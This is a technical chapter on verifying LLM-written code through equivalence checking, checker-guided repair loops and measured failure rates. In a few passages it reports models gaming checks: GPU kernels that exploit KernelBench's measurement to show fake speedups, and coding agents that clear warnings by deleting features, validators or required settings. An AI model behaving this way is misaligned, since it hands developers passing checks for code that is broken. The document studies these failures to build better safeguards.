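When a language model translates, optimises or refactors existing code, an equivalence checker can use the old program in place of a contract. This can save time, since writing the contracts for one Scania module took an engineer about two weeks. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026), six models had explicit instructions to avoid unsafe changes, but all six still produced refactorings that behaved differently from the original.

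### Running both versions on the same input

Suppose a language model replaces the four shifts in the original `read_u32` with a single copy:

```c
uint32_t read_u32_new(const uint8_t *p) {
    uint32_t v;
    memcpy(&v, p, sizeof v);
    return v;
}
```

This harness lets CBMC compare the two functions:

```c
void check_same(void) {
    uint8_t a[4], b[4];
    for (int i = 0; i < 4; i++)
        b[i] = a[i];
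    assert(read_u32(a) == read_u32_new(b));
    for (int i = 0; i < 4; i++)
        assert(a[i] == b[i]);
}
```

The bytes in `a` can have any values, and `b` is a copy of them. The first assertion compares the results. The last loop compares the effects on memory, so it would catch a rewrite that also changed the message.

The old and new versions give the same results on a little-endian machine, which stores the least significant byte of a number first, as nearly all laptops and phones do. On a big-endian machine, the bytes `01 00 00 00` give 1 in the old version and 16,777,216 in the new one. CBMC finds such a case with the option `--big-endian`. A developer who checks the rewrite only for a laptop could break the program on other hardware.

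### When the original has undefined behaviour

CBMC 6 also reports the sign-bit shift in the old function when the fourth byte is 128 or more. The old function has undefined behavior for these inputs, so there is no correct result for the new function to match. The new function is well defined for them, which is an improvement and no reason to reject it.

The right relation is therefore *refinement*. Wherever the old program is defined, the new one must be defined too and do the same thing. Elsewhere it may do anything. If S is the old program and T the new one, and both give one result per input, a counterexample is any input x that satisfies

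def_S(x) ∧ (¬def_T(x) ∨ S(x) ≠ T(x))

where def_S(x) means that S has no undefined behaviour on x. For `read_u32`, def_S holds when p[3] < 128 and def_T always holds, so on a little-endian machine the formula has no solution. With the roles reversed, p[3] = 128 is a solution. Replacing the shifts with `memcpy` is therefore acceptable on that machine, but replacing `memcpy` with the shifts is not.

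In the harness, `__CPROVER_assume(a[3] < 128);` restricts the comparison to inputs on which the old function is defined. The same assumption hid a real fault when the goal was to check `read_u32` itself. It is legitimate here, but it leaves the new function unchecked on half of all inputs, so a rewrite that returned 0 for all of that half would pass. Those inputs matter in `decode`, so it is better to add the missing cast to the old function and compare the rewrite with the repaired version.

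Compiler developers rely on refinement for the same reason. Alive2 compares functions before and after an optimisation in LLVM IR, the intermediate language that both the C compiler Clang and the Rust compiler produce. *Alive2 Part 1* gives an example in which the old function divides `x` by `y`, and the new one does the same except that it returns 8888 when `y` is 0. Alive2 accepts this change and rejects the reverse, because LLVM leaves division by zero undefined. Lopes and Regehr ran Alive2 on LLVM's suite of about 22,000 test files, which all passed, and found 27 compiler bugs. Many of the tests only checked the output for an expected instruction and did not compare the code's behaviour before and after the optimisation.

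### Loops that do not line up

A checker can unroll the loops in both versions, but the result then covers only as many passes as it unrolled. To cover any number of passes, it has to relate the loops to each other. For example, the section on bounded model checking has a version of `decode` that keeps a separate variable `pos`. If both loops run in step, then before every pass both have the same `i`, `pos` equals 4 + 4i, and both have written the same words so far. One pass of each loop preserves these facts, so the outputs agree for messages of any length. Unlike the ACSL contract, this proof doesn't need to state what a decoded word should be, but a person or a tool still has to find the relation between the loops.

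An optimised loop often does more work per pass than the original. Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Vectorizer*, asked GPT-4 to rewrite 149 small C loops with vector instructions, which process eight integers at once. One pass of a typical new loop does the work of eight passes of the old one, so they unrolled the old loop eight times before giving both versions to Alive2.

The paper also assumes that the arrays do not overlap and that the number of loop passes is a multiple of eight. Without the first assumption, Alive2 finds a counterexample for the loop `a[i] = b[i] + 1` in which `b[1]` and `a[0]` are the same memory, so each pass depends on the one before. The second assumption hides a serious problem, because the paper's vector version of this loop has no code for leftover elements and would write 16 elements to an array of 10.

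GPT-4 had up to 100 attempts at each loop. Random tests rejected every attempt for 24 loops. Alive2 confirmed or refuted the rewrites of 43 of the other 125 loops before any simplification. The researchers simplified the remaining problems, for example by unrolling the original loop in the C source or by comparing one array element at a time. In total, Alive2 confirmed 57 rewrites, refuted 37 that had passed the tests, and was inconclusive on 31. Each confirmation covers only a single pass of the vector loop.

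One of the refuted rewrites reads from an array `c` on every pass through the loop, while the original reads it only when an element of another array is zero or negative. The extra reads can cause undefined behaviour, and the tests missed this because such behaviour does not show up in every run.

Pointers make these checks harder. Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model* that, without further information, a checker has to assume each memory operation may touch any live object, so the solver has to handle a very large number of cases.

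### Translating C to Rust

Translation is harder to check because the two programs are in different languages. *VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by producing two Rust programs from the same source.

1. A compiler turns the original into WebAssembly, a low-level format that web browsers can run, and a tool called rWasm turns that into Rust. The result is almost unreadable, but it should behave like the original.
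2. A language model writes a readable Rust version.
3. VERT generates a harness that passes the same input to both Rust programs and asserts that the outputs are equal.
4. It runs random tests, then Kani without unwinding assertions, then Kani with them. Each stage has two minutes.

If a check fails, the language model tries again, up to 20 times, with any counterexamples in the prompt. The main experiment used Claude-2, a model from 2023. Of 520 C programs, 339 had a translation that compiled. Of these, 209 passed the random tests, 193 passed Kani's bounded check and 15 passed the full check. Even the full check is limited, because the harness generates lists no longer than the one in a sample call.

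Loops were the main obstacle. Of the programs that Kani failed to verify, 86% looped explicitly over an input. The researchers also tried 14 programs that make heavy use of pointers. Seven passed the random tests, and two of those also passed the bounded check. They tried the deductive verifier Verus on the other five and proved three by hand, but a 15-line function that parses an integer needed 92 lines of specification and proof.

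VERT's check also differs slightly from refinement, because WebAssembly gives a fixed meaning to some operations that C leaves undefined, and the Rust version has to match it. The developer probably wants this for the sign-bit shift. But when the program reads past a buffer, the WebAssembly version could return stray bytes, and VERT would then reject a Rust version that sensibly returned an error.

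*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) compares the original C with the Rust translation. It compiles both to LLVM IR and runs them with KLEE, a symbolic execution tool that expresses each output as a formula over the inputs. RustAssure then turns the two formulas into graphs and counts the edits needed to make one match the other. If no edits are needed, the outputs agree on the paths that KLEE explored. If the graphs differ, the outputs may still be equal, as with x + x and 2x. Bai and Palit chose graph comparison over an SMT solver to keep the implementation simple.

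The paper tests four language models on five C libraries and programs with 176 functions. GPT-4o did best and produced Rust that compiled for 158 of them. Of 328 output values, 237 (72%) had identical formulas. Some of the other 91 reflect real bugs and some are false alarms. The paper's summary incorrectly reports the 72% as the share of functions that were equivalent.

Across the four models, RustAssure found 12 subtle bugs. One is in a function that reads a character from UTF-8 text. For the invalid bytes `C2 41`, the C version stores the first byte, C2, in an output parameter. The Rust version stores 02, a half-decoded value, because the language model left out one assignment. The library's tests did not check that parameter for invalid text. In another function, the language model translated a C `switch` into a Rust `match` but did not reproduce C's behavior of continuing into the next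 case unless a statement such as `break` prevents it.

### Relating different data layouts

C and Rust often store the same data differently. C code typically passes an array as a pointer and a separate length, while a Rust `Vec` holds a capacity, a pointer and a length in one structure. RustAssure handles this by forcing a C-like layout on Rust structures and following the pointer inside a `Vec` to its contents.

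Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) use a more general method in their tool R2C2, described in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*. For each pair of representations, they define the abstract value that both stand for, here a list of numbers. The proof starts both programs with the same list and shows that they still agree at the end, even if their bytes in memory differ. R2C2 supports lists, strings, two-dimensional tables, files and structures that do not refer to themselves, so it could not yet handle the linked list from the section on VeriFast.

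In the paper's main example, a function copies an array, sorts the copy and looks for two equal neighbours. The C version compares elements `i` and `i - 1`, with `i` starting at 1, while the Rust version slides a two-element window along the list. The proof relates the loops through the condition that the window starts at position `i - 1`. For the two sorting functions, the proof relies on specifications that each rearranges its input into sorted order, rather than examining their code.

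An AI agent writes the program-specific part of each proof, and the proof assistant Rocq checks it. The agent is not allowed to change the theorem. It can instead try to show that the programs differ by proposing an input, and R2C2 runs both versions on it.

R2C2 proved 486 of 519 translations correct without any bound on loops and found three incorrect ones. It could not decide the other 30. Checking a translation took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. The C programs are nearly the same ones that VERT used, but the results are not directly comparable because a much newer language model wrote the translations and R2C2 had far more time. The programs are short, averaging 13 lines.

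The table separates the outcomes for the four systems. The figures for VERT are for Claude-2 and those for RustAssure are for GPT-4o.

| System | Proved without a loop bound | Equal only within a bound or on explored paths | Shown to differ | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT, 520 C programs | 15, for lists of limited length | 178 | 130 failed random tests | 16 passed the tests but not Kani's bounded check, and 181 never compiled |
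| LLM-Vectorizer, 149 loops | 0 | 57 | 61 (24 by tests, 37 by Alive2) | 31 |
| RustAssure, 328 output values | 0 | 237 | No separate count | 91 have different formulas |
| R2C2, 519 C programs | 486 | 0 | 3 | 30 |

R2C2's proofs assume that its formal description of LLVM IR and its models of about 100 library functions and built-in operations are correct. They apply to the source code and the final program only if the compilers are correct too. Compilation can also produce false counterexamples. Clang normally compiles the sign-bit shift in `read_u32` to an ordinary shift that LLVM defines for every byte. R2C2 could then report a difference when the fourth byte is 128 or more, even though C leaves the shift undefined for those values and the Rust version may therefore return anything. A person therefore has to review each counterexample.

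### Changed interfaces, input and output

A rewrite often changes how callers use a function. The C version of `decode` returns a null pointer for a message that is too short, and the Rust version returns `None`. Before a checker can compare the two versions, someone has to state that these results correspond. They must also decide what should happen when memory runs out, since a careful C version returns null and the Rust version stops the program. In R2C2, a language model matches the arguments of the two functions. A reviewer should check this match, because it determines what the checker proves.

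*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) compares only what a client of the code can observe when a refactoring moves or renames code inside a project. The new version must compile, and the public methods that both versions share must have the same visible effects, but internal helpers can change freely.

R2C2 records every interaction a program has with the outside world, including the arguments and the response, because comparing return values is not enough for a program that reads or writes files. Each sequence of interactions that the Rust program can produce must also be possible for the C program. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this method on a small image compression library.

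*Heimdall* (2026) translates C programs for eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the Linux kernel, and accepts a translation only after a symbolic equivalence check. VERT's method does not work for these programs because there is no way to convert them to WebAssembly.

### GPU kernels, database queries and compiler output

A GPU kernel is a function that a graphics processor runs in many threads at once. Companies have a strong incentive to let language models optimise kernels, and tests are a poor safeguard. *LARK* (2026) reports that some generated kernels exploited the way KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, measures results, and so passed its checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

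*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey et al., 2025) presents Volta, the first equivalence checker for machine-learning GPU kernels. Volta is sound, and for a defined class of kernels it is also complete, so it can confirm every equivalent pair in that class. It has verified matrix multiplications, convolutions and the attention computations used in language models.

Comparing programs that use floating-point numbers requires a definition of "equal", because each operation rounds its result and the order of additions therefore matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 is 1, but 10^8 + (−10^8 + 1) is 0. A parallel kernel almost always adds numbers in a different order from the original, so requiring identical bits would reject most useful optimisations. Treating the values as exact real numbers avoids this problem but can hide errors. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels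 Correct and Safe* (2026) reasons about floating-point values in the proof assistant Lean, under explicit assumptions, and found faults in generated kernels that both tests and proofs over real numbers had missed.

SQL database queries are easier to check because they are short and have no explicit loops. *SpotIt* (2025) found that checkers based on SMT solvers can already handle a large fraction of practical queries, often within seconds. Some of these checkers cover tables of any size, and others only small ones. *SeQLean* (2026) first tries an automatic proof and a search for counterexamples, and uses a language model only if both fail. Lean must check what the model proposes before a pair of queries counts as proved or refuted. However, *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (2025) notes that provers for SQL equivalence typically support only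 a subset of the language.

The same division of work is spreading to compilers. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) presents Trivet, in which a language model writes a proof that one LLVM function refines another and Lean checks it. Trivet can also prove that a counterexample is genuine. The evaluation covers 148 LLVM transformations.

### Asking a language model whether two programs are equivalent

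Asking a language model whether the two versions are equivalent would be much simpler. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. The best model, o3-mini, was right 78.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No model exceeded 62.3% on GPU code.

The models tended to classify programs that looked different as behaving differently. On GPU code, o3-mini correctly classified 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. It also made the more dangerous mistake of classifying inequivalent programs as equivalent. In one pair that it had correctly judged equivalent, an instruction that makes threads wait for each other was removed. The threads could then read data before it was ready, but o3-mini still classified the programs as equivalent.

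Newer studies suggest that a model's verdict is still weak evidence, although current models would presumably score higher than these older ones. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) found that models were much less accurate on programs that people had written in C++, Java and Python than on the synthetic programs in earlier benchmarks. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) asked for proofs as well as verdicts, and models with similar accuracy on verdicts differed widely in how many valid proofs they produced. GPT-6-Luna's proofs passed the checker in 40.5% of cases at first and in 73.5% after the model received feedback.

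Each of the 200 tasks in *OEIS-Equiv* (2026) pairs a short program with one that DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote from a description of the same number sequence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could not prove any of its own programs equivalent to their counterparts, and the other five models each proved at most three. R2C2 has a much higher success rate, but on different tasks and in a setup where an agent receives prepared proof rules and can revise a failed proof.

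Language models are more useful for finding a proof or a counterexample than for judging whether the two programs are equivalent. A bare "yes" gives a reviewer nothing to check, but a proof checker can check a proof and anyone can run a counterexample.

### Bugs that carry over from the original

An equivalence check treats the old program as correct, so a faithful rewrite keeps its bugs. For example, a translation of the VibeOS function `net_ping` must reproduce the original's failure on very short timeouts to pass, because the faulty division is well defined in C. If a language model fixes the bug during the translation, the checker reports a counterexample, and the reviewer has to recognise the change as an improvement.

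Undefined behaviour has the opposite effect, because refinement allows the new program to do anything where the original's behaviour is undefined. If the original `decode` reads past the buffer on some input, the direct Rust translation can panic on that input and still pass the check, even though an attacker could use the panic to crash the program. It is therefore worth checking the original for undefined behaviour before using it as a reference, and checking the translation separately for panics.

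## Sending warnings and counterexamples back to the language model for repair

When a checker finds a fault in generated code, a developer can fix it by hand or send the report back to the language model. *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (2023) was an early attempt to send reports back, using Bandit, a pattern-based security scanner for Python. Most later systems follow similar steps.

1. The language model generates a program.
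2. A script compiles the program and runs any tests.
3. The script runs the checker and selects one or more findings, often the most serious.
4. The script sends back the code with the location of each finding and any trace.
5. The language model returns a new version, and the script repeats the checks.
6. The loop stops when the checker reports nothing or after a fixed number of rounds, typically three to ten.

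### What to send back

Reports differ in how much of the diagnosis they leave to the language model. The options for reporting the missing length check in `decode` are below.

| Signal | Example | What the language model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule name | "Out-of-bounds read" | Where the fault is and what causes it |
| Warning with its line | The same, at `p[0]` in `read_u32` | Which caller passes a bad pointer |
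| Data-flow path | The count travels from `buf` through `n` to the loop's limit | Which values cause the failure |
| Counterexample | `len` = 4 and the bytes `01 00 00 00`, so the first pass reads byte 4 | How to repair it |

The line number can be misleading here, because the bad read happens in `read_u32` but the missing check belongs in `decode`. *Agent That Debugs* (2025) describes a similar C program, which fails because a variable is zero. Given only the crash location, the language model misdiagnosed the fault. Given the error message, it diagnosed the fault correctly, and given an input that triggers the crash, it chose the right repair strategy but still wrote an incorrect patch. It succeeded only after it used a debugger to trace the zero back to `main`.

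The clearest comparison of different kinds of feedback comes from a task other than code repair. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a language model answered questions about what a machine must do, and an SMT solver checked the answers against the requirements. When only the feedback varied, final accuracy was 55.4% with no feedback, 58.5% when the model was told only that its answer was rejected, 80.0% when it was also shown the violated requirement, and 98.5% when it was given a counterexample as well.

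The gain is much smaller for Python programs that fail their tests. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) found that sending back a trace of one failing run solved 78.4% of the tasks, compared with 76.8% for generating a new program. On competitive programming problems, a trace did not help, perhaps because the whole algorithm was often wrong. The paper recommends showing one trace at a time.

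*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) compared CodeQL's warnings with versions that GPT-4o had rewritten to explain the danger and the necessary change. The rewritten warnings tended to produce more repairs, but the difference was modest.

### Counterexamples from ESBMC

ESBMC-AI sends a language model the violated property, the stack trace and the counterexample from ESBMC. In *A New Era in Software Security*, Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues tested ESBMC-AI with GPT-4o on 50,000 programs from FormAI, a collection of C programs written by language models. ESBMC found a fault in 31,801 of them. The repair rates come from a sample of 1,337 programs, whose patches the researchers also reviewed by hand. The table shows the results after one round of repair, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

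| Fault | Repaired |
|---|---|
| Array index below the lower bound | 174 of 182 (96%) |
| Buffer overflow in `fscanf` | 220 of 241 (91%) |
| Buffer overflow in `scanf` | 160 of 175 (91%) |
| Division by zero | 115 of 133 (86%) |
| Null pointer | 184 of 229 (80%) |
| Overflow in an addition | 52 of 73 (71%) |
| Memory that is never freed | 91 of 187 (49%) |
| Array index above the upper bound | 48 of 117 (41%) |

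The two kinds of array error need different repairs. An index below the lower bound often arose when an input function such as `fgets` failed and returned a null pointer, but the program still wrote to position `len - 1`. Checking the function's result and the length prevents this. For an index above the upper bound, GPT-4o often just made the buffer one element longer. In one program, ESBMC reported that the index could reach 80 in an 80-byte buffer and, after the change, that it could reach 81 in an 81-byte buffer.

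Repairing an addition often moved the overflow to a later calculation. For instance, in (A + B) × 1000, the multiplication can still overflow after the addition is fixed. A second round raised the repair rate for these faults to 88%.

Tihanyi and colleagues report that language models repaired 31–37% of faults without ESBMC's output and 80–90% with it. The 80–90% range leaves out the harder faults in the table. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of the counterexample, because a model without ESBMC's output has to find the fault as well as repair it.

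Passing ESBMC's check is fairly weak evidence in this experiment. The repair loop ran ESBMC for at most 10 seconds with an unwinding bound of 1 and no unwinding assertions, so it covered at most the first iteration of each loop in the code. The manual review is therefore important, and a team that uses the same repair loop without one should run a slower check with a higher bound before accepting the final version.

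### Warnings from static analyzers

Sriram and colleagues combined warnings with advice drawn from earlier repairs. Their system compiles each program with GCC, runs CodeQL and allows up to three repairs. It also finds similar earlier tasks in its records and turns them into short instructions, such as "check the return value of `scanf`". On 5,000 C tasks, the share of programs with security defects fell from 49% to 19% for CodeLlama 7B and from 35% to 15% for DeepSeek Coder 1.3B.

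Those shares are of all tasks, including those whose programs did not compile and so could not show a defect. Among the programs that compiled, the share without CodeQL findings rose from 11% to 73% for CodeLlama and from 40% to 81% for DeepSeek Coder. (The paper gives 65% instead of 40%, apparently because it divided by all tasks.) The experiment does not separate the effect of the warnings from that of the retrieved advice or the extra attempts. The system also keeps the attempt with the best score, which is partly based on CodeQL's findings, so CodeQL's count probably overstates the improvement.

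*Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could find faults themselves before repairing them. Four models that are now old, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, wrote C solutions to simple tasks. The researchers kept the 89 tasks for which every solution compiled. The analyzer Infer reported 44 issues in these programs, 5 of them false alarms.

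The language models were poor at finding these faults unaided. When asked whether a file contained a particular kind of fault, Llama 3 8B found 1 of 25 cases. Gemma found 23 but also flagged most of the safe files.

The language models did much better when the prompt included one of Infer's findings. Each model tried to repair all 44 issues in up to six rounds, and between them they removed the issue in 131 of the 170 cases that Infer could recheck (77%). Llama 3 70B and Mixtral each removed 89%. Only one of the 39 remaining findings was a real fault. The models had more trouble repairing programs that gave wrong results, correcting between 13% and 59% of them when given the failed tests.

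*Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) sent GPT-4o warnings about Python code from Bandit and Pylint, a general code-quality checker, for up to ten rounds. The loop accepted a new version only if its weighted score was at least as good as before, and a security issue counted several times as much as a style issue. The share of programs with security warnings fell from over 40% to between 13% and 15%. Sending one issue at a time worked worst, and sending three to five worked well. Many programs stopped improving after the third or fourth round.

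### Whether code with fewer warnings is more secure

Each of these three studies used the same analyzer to guide the repairs and to measure security. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) used a separate measure. For one of its benchmarks, 73 Python tasks chosen because typical solutions trigger warnings, GPT-5.1 judged whether each program worked and was secure. GPT-5.1 is an imperfect judge, but it agreed with each of two experts on more than 70% of a sample, while the experts agreed with each other on 66%.

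The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three language models tested.

| Method | Works and is secure | Works and has no warnings | Output tokens, relative to no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1 |
| Semgrep warnings during generation | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7 |
| Repeated repair with Bandit reports | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8 |
| Self-review without an analyzer | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3 |

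Self-review produced nearly as many secure programs as the analyzers did, although it left far more warnings. Much of the gain may therefore come from having the language model review its code again. The analyzers' main advantage was lower token use. Repeated repair with Bandit reports used about half as many tokens as self-review, and supplying warnings during generation used less than a tenth as many.

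The share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 combinations of four ways of using an analyzer and three language models, but the share that was actually secure rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek. The Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, often broke the program when a repair required restructuring it. For example, after warnings about Python's `eval`, which runs text as code, the larger Qwen model solved 2 of 63 cases and broke the program in 23. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 and broke none.

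A repair loop also cannot fix flaws that the analyzer doesn't detect. On another benchmark, Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed security tests.

### Results with 2026 coding agents

Larger repairs seem harder. In *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) ran repair loops on web applications and checked the results with functional tests and simulated attacks. The loops helped most when the language model repaired a single file and least when it repaired a whole project.

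Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested recent language models on whole projects through the coding agent Claude Code. The agent worked on 25 pull requests with planted defects in C++, Rust, Python, TypeScript and Java, with five runs for each. It either reviewed the change without help or received findings from CodeAssure, a checker sold by Wynter's company. CodeAssure also reports when the agent deletes a file that the pull request added, but Wynter turned this check off in some runs.

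| Language model | Repaired: alone / with findings / without the deletion check | Feature removed, of 125 runs: alone / with findings / without the deletion check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% / 69% / 54% | 13 / 7 / 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% / 90% / 70% | 31 / 2 / 29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% / 93% / 85% | 44 / 0 / 17 |

A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept its feature. The improvement is large, but most of the defects broke project rules that are not evident from the code, such as a ban on imports between two layers. When the defect was evident from the code alone, the agents fixed it in 14 or 15 of 15 runs without help. The results are therefore little evidence of how much a current agent would gain from a warning about a memory error.

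### How repair loops go wrong

The easiest way to clear a finding is often to remove the code that triggers it. In `decode`, adding `if (n > 0) return NULL;` after reading the count would clear CBMC's reports for three of the four faults, leaving only the sign-bit shift, but the function would no longer decode anything. A test with the 12-byte message that contains 7 and 9 would then fail, so the loop should rerun the tests after every change.

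Checking for deleted files is not enough. Wynter found 21 Python repairs that kept the file but removed the behaviour the pull request had added. In two pull requests, for instance, the agent deleted a validator that relied on a forbidden import.

A repair can also look right but break the program. In an example from Blyth and colleagues, Bandit warned about an SQL query built by inserting a table name into the query string. GPT-4o replaced the name with a `?` placeholder, the standard remedy for values. SQLite does not allow placeholders for table names, so the query always fails, and the function catches the error and returns `None`. The paper counts the issue as resolved. The repair loop rejects a version that fails tests the previous version passed, but this check could not protect the over 60% of initial programs that already failed their tests.

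Dolcetti and colleagues found that some repairs stop the program from compiling, so Infer could not check those versions. The repair loop should count them as failures.

False alarms can lead a language model to remove code that the task requires. Lunghi and colleagues used web server tasks in which the program had to accept connections from outside its container. Semgrep warns about the setting that allows this, and the language models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. It is therefore safer to filter out findings that contradict the specification before the language model sees them. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) has a language model classify each warning as real or false, then repair the code or suppress the warning. It prefers narrow suppressions, because one that covers a whole class could hide later faults. A reviewer should still check each new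 suppression, since the classification may be wrong.

Agents may edit correct code even without a false alarm. When Wynter asked them to review five correct pull requests and fix any problems, they made unnecessary code edits in 61 of 75 runs and deleted the feature in another 5. CodeAssure reported no problems in these pull requests, and agents told to fix its findings changed nothing. The wording of the instructions may explain part of the difference.

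An incomplete list of findings can make an agent stop too early. One pull request broke four calls to a function, but CodeAssure reported only one of them. Haiku fixed just that call in four of five runs, although it had repaired the defect every time without CodeAssure's findings. The prompt should include an instruction to look for related cases.

More rounds also give the language model more chances to introduce faults. Blyth and colleagues found that 5% of rounds added security issues. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports that security got worse in 28.6% of GPT-4o's refinement chains even when the prompts asked for more secure code, sometimes because the language model removed validation. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) recommends at most three rounds between human reviews. The loop should also keep the best version so far, since the last one may be worse.

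Before accepting that version, a developer should run a checker that the loop did not use and that works differently from the first one. Semgrep and Bandit share rules for common patterns, and Lunghi and colleagues found that the two tools' warning counts rose and fell together. A bounded model checker would be a better second check on C code repaired with CodeQL. Sriram and colleagues used KLEE as a check outside their loop, but they report only how many programs it could analyse, not how many violations it found.

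The developer can also compare the repaired program with the earlier version, using a harness like the one for `read_u32` in the previous section. The comparison should again exclude inputs on which the earlier version has undefined behaviour. For the `decode` repair that returns null for every positive count, CBMC would find a difference on a valid 8-byte message with a count of 1.

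## How often generated code fails a formal check

The benefit of checking and repair depends on how often generated code is faulty. The largest measurements come from FormAI, the collection of C programs used for the ESBMC-AI results in the previous section. They suggest that more than half of generated programs fail, but the figure depends heavily on the checker's settings and on what counts as a fault.

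### FormAI and FormAI-v2

*The FormAI Dataset* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2023) describes 112,000 C programs that GPT-3.5 wrote. Each prompt combined one of 200 topics, such as a table game or a QR code reader, with one of 100 styles, such as "happy" or "mathematical". The prompts specified at least 50 lines of code that compiles and did not mention security. The researchers kept only programs that compiled, which averaged 79 lines.

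ESBMC had 30 seconds for each program and, as in the repair experiment, examined at most the first pass through each loop. It found a violation in 57,389 programs, or 51.24% of the total. Excluding the 5,861 programs that have no label because ESBMC crashed on them, the rate is 54.1%. The paper puts the other 48,749 programs in a single group that combines passes with timeouts and errors.

FormAI-v2 uses the same prompt with nine language models. In *How secure is AI-generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) collected 331,000 programs, removed near-duplicates and checked the remaining 310,531. This time they ran ESBMC with k-induction, so a pass covers any number of loop iterations, and set a limit of 500 seconds per program.

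Each program received one of four labels. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, leaves out timeouts and errors.

| Language model | Violation found | No violation | Timeout | Checker error | Violation found, among programs with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 67.0% | 11.6% | 16.3% | 5.1% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.1% | 7.3% | 26.1% | 1.6% | 90% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 63.9% | 9.5% | 24.1% | 2.5% | 87% |
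| Falcon2-11B | 63.2% | 10.3% | 24.6% | 2.0% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.1% | 8.4% | 25.9% | 3.7% | 88% |
| Falcon-180B | 62.1% | 6.5% | 28.7% | 2.8% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.1% | 4.2% | 36.8% | 1.9% | 93% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 52.7% | 15.5% | 29.5% | 2.4% | 77% |
| Llama2-13B | 51.3% | 12.4% | 31.8% | 4.6% | 81% |
| All | 62.1% | 8.3% | 27.0% | 2.7% | 88% |

These figures do not support a ranking of the language models. GPT-4o-mini has the third-lowest share of programs with a violation, partly because ESBMC ran out of time on so many of its programs. It has the highest share among programs with a verdict, but the fewest violations per line of code.

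The rate for GPT-3.5 rose from 51% to 65% between the two studies. Most of the increase probably comes from the stronger checker settings, as a trial on 1,000 programs suggests. Using k-induction, ESBMC found violations in 336 of them with a limit of one second per program, and in 491 with a limit of 300 seconds.

### What the violations are

ESBMC reported 765,366 violations in FormAI-v2, about four for each program that failed. Null pointers account for 37.8% of these violations, and buffer overflows in `scanf`, C's standard function for reading typed input, account for another 28.0%. Overflows in integer addition, subtraction and multiplication make up about 6%. The paper does not report how many programs would pass if ESBMC ignored the two most common types.

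ESBMC applies the `scanf` label to calls that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The call `scanf("%s", name)` copies a word of any length into a fixed buffer, which is a serious fault. The call `scanf("%d", &number)` stores one integer in an integer variable and cannot overflow a buffer. In the paper's introductory example, GPT-4 wrote a program that reads two integers and adds them, and ESBMC reported two buffer overflows as well as an overflow in the addition.

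When a program reads an integer this way, the variable keeps its old value if the user types letters, and C does not define the result if the number is too large. These are weaknesses, but neither is a buffer overflow, so the 2023 paper's argument that counterexamples eliminate false positives is hard to accept for these reports. The published counts do not separate the two kinds of call, so they do not show how many of the 214,255 `scanf` reports are real overflows.

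The same example shows how a correct repair can count as a failure. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to avoid integer overflow, it added this test:

```c
if ((number1 > 0 && number2 > INT_MAX - number1) ||
    (number1 < 0 && number2 < INT_MIN - number1))
```

This is a standard overflow test, and it works if the program runs it before the addition. Tihanyi and colleagues present it as a failed fix, but the printed excerpt does not show where the addition is.

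Many of the null-pointer violations probably come from unchecked allocations, because ESBMC assumes by default that `malloc` can return null, but the papers do not report what share do. The fault is real, but its importance depends on the program. In a demonstration program that requests 40 bytes, `malloc` will almost never fail, and a crash would do little harm. The fault matters more in `decode`, where an attacker chooses the size of the request.

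These programs are short and self-contained, with no callers or users to protect, unlike most deployed code. Tihanyi and colleagues argue that they resemble real code because they use C keywords such as `if` and `return` about as often. This is weak evidence, because keyword counts do not show where a program's input comes from or what its callers guarantee. The failure rate for deployed code could be higher or lower, since short examples often leave out error handling that a project would require but also avoid the complicated interactions of a large system. For comparison, Sun and colleagues confirmed bugs in 13 of 600 functions in VibeOS after filtering the reports.

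### Human-written programs fail too

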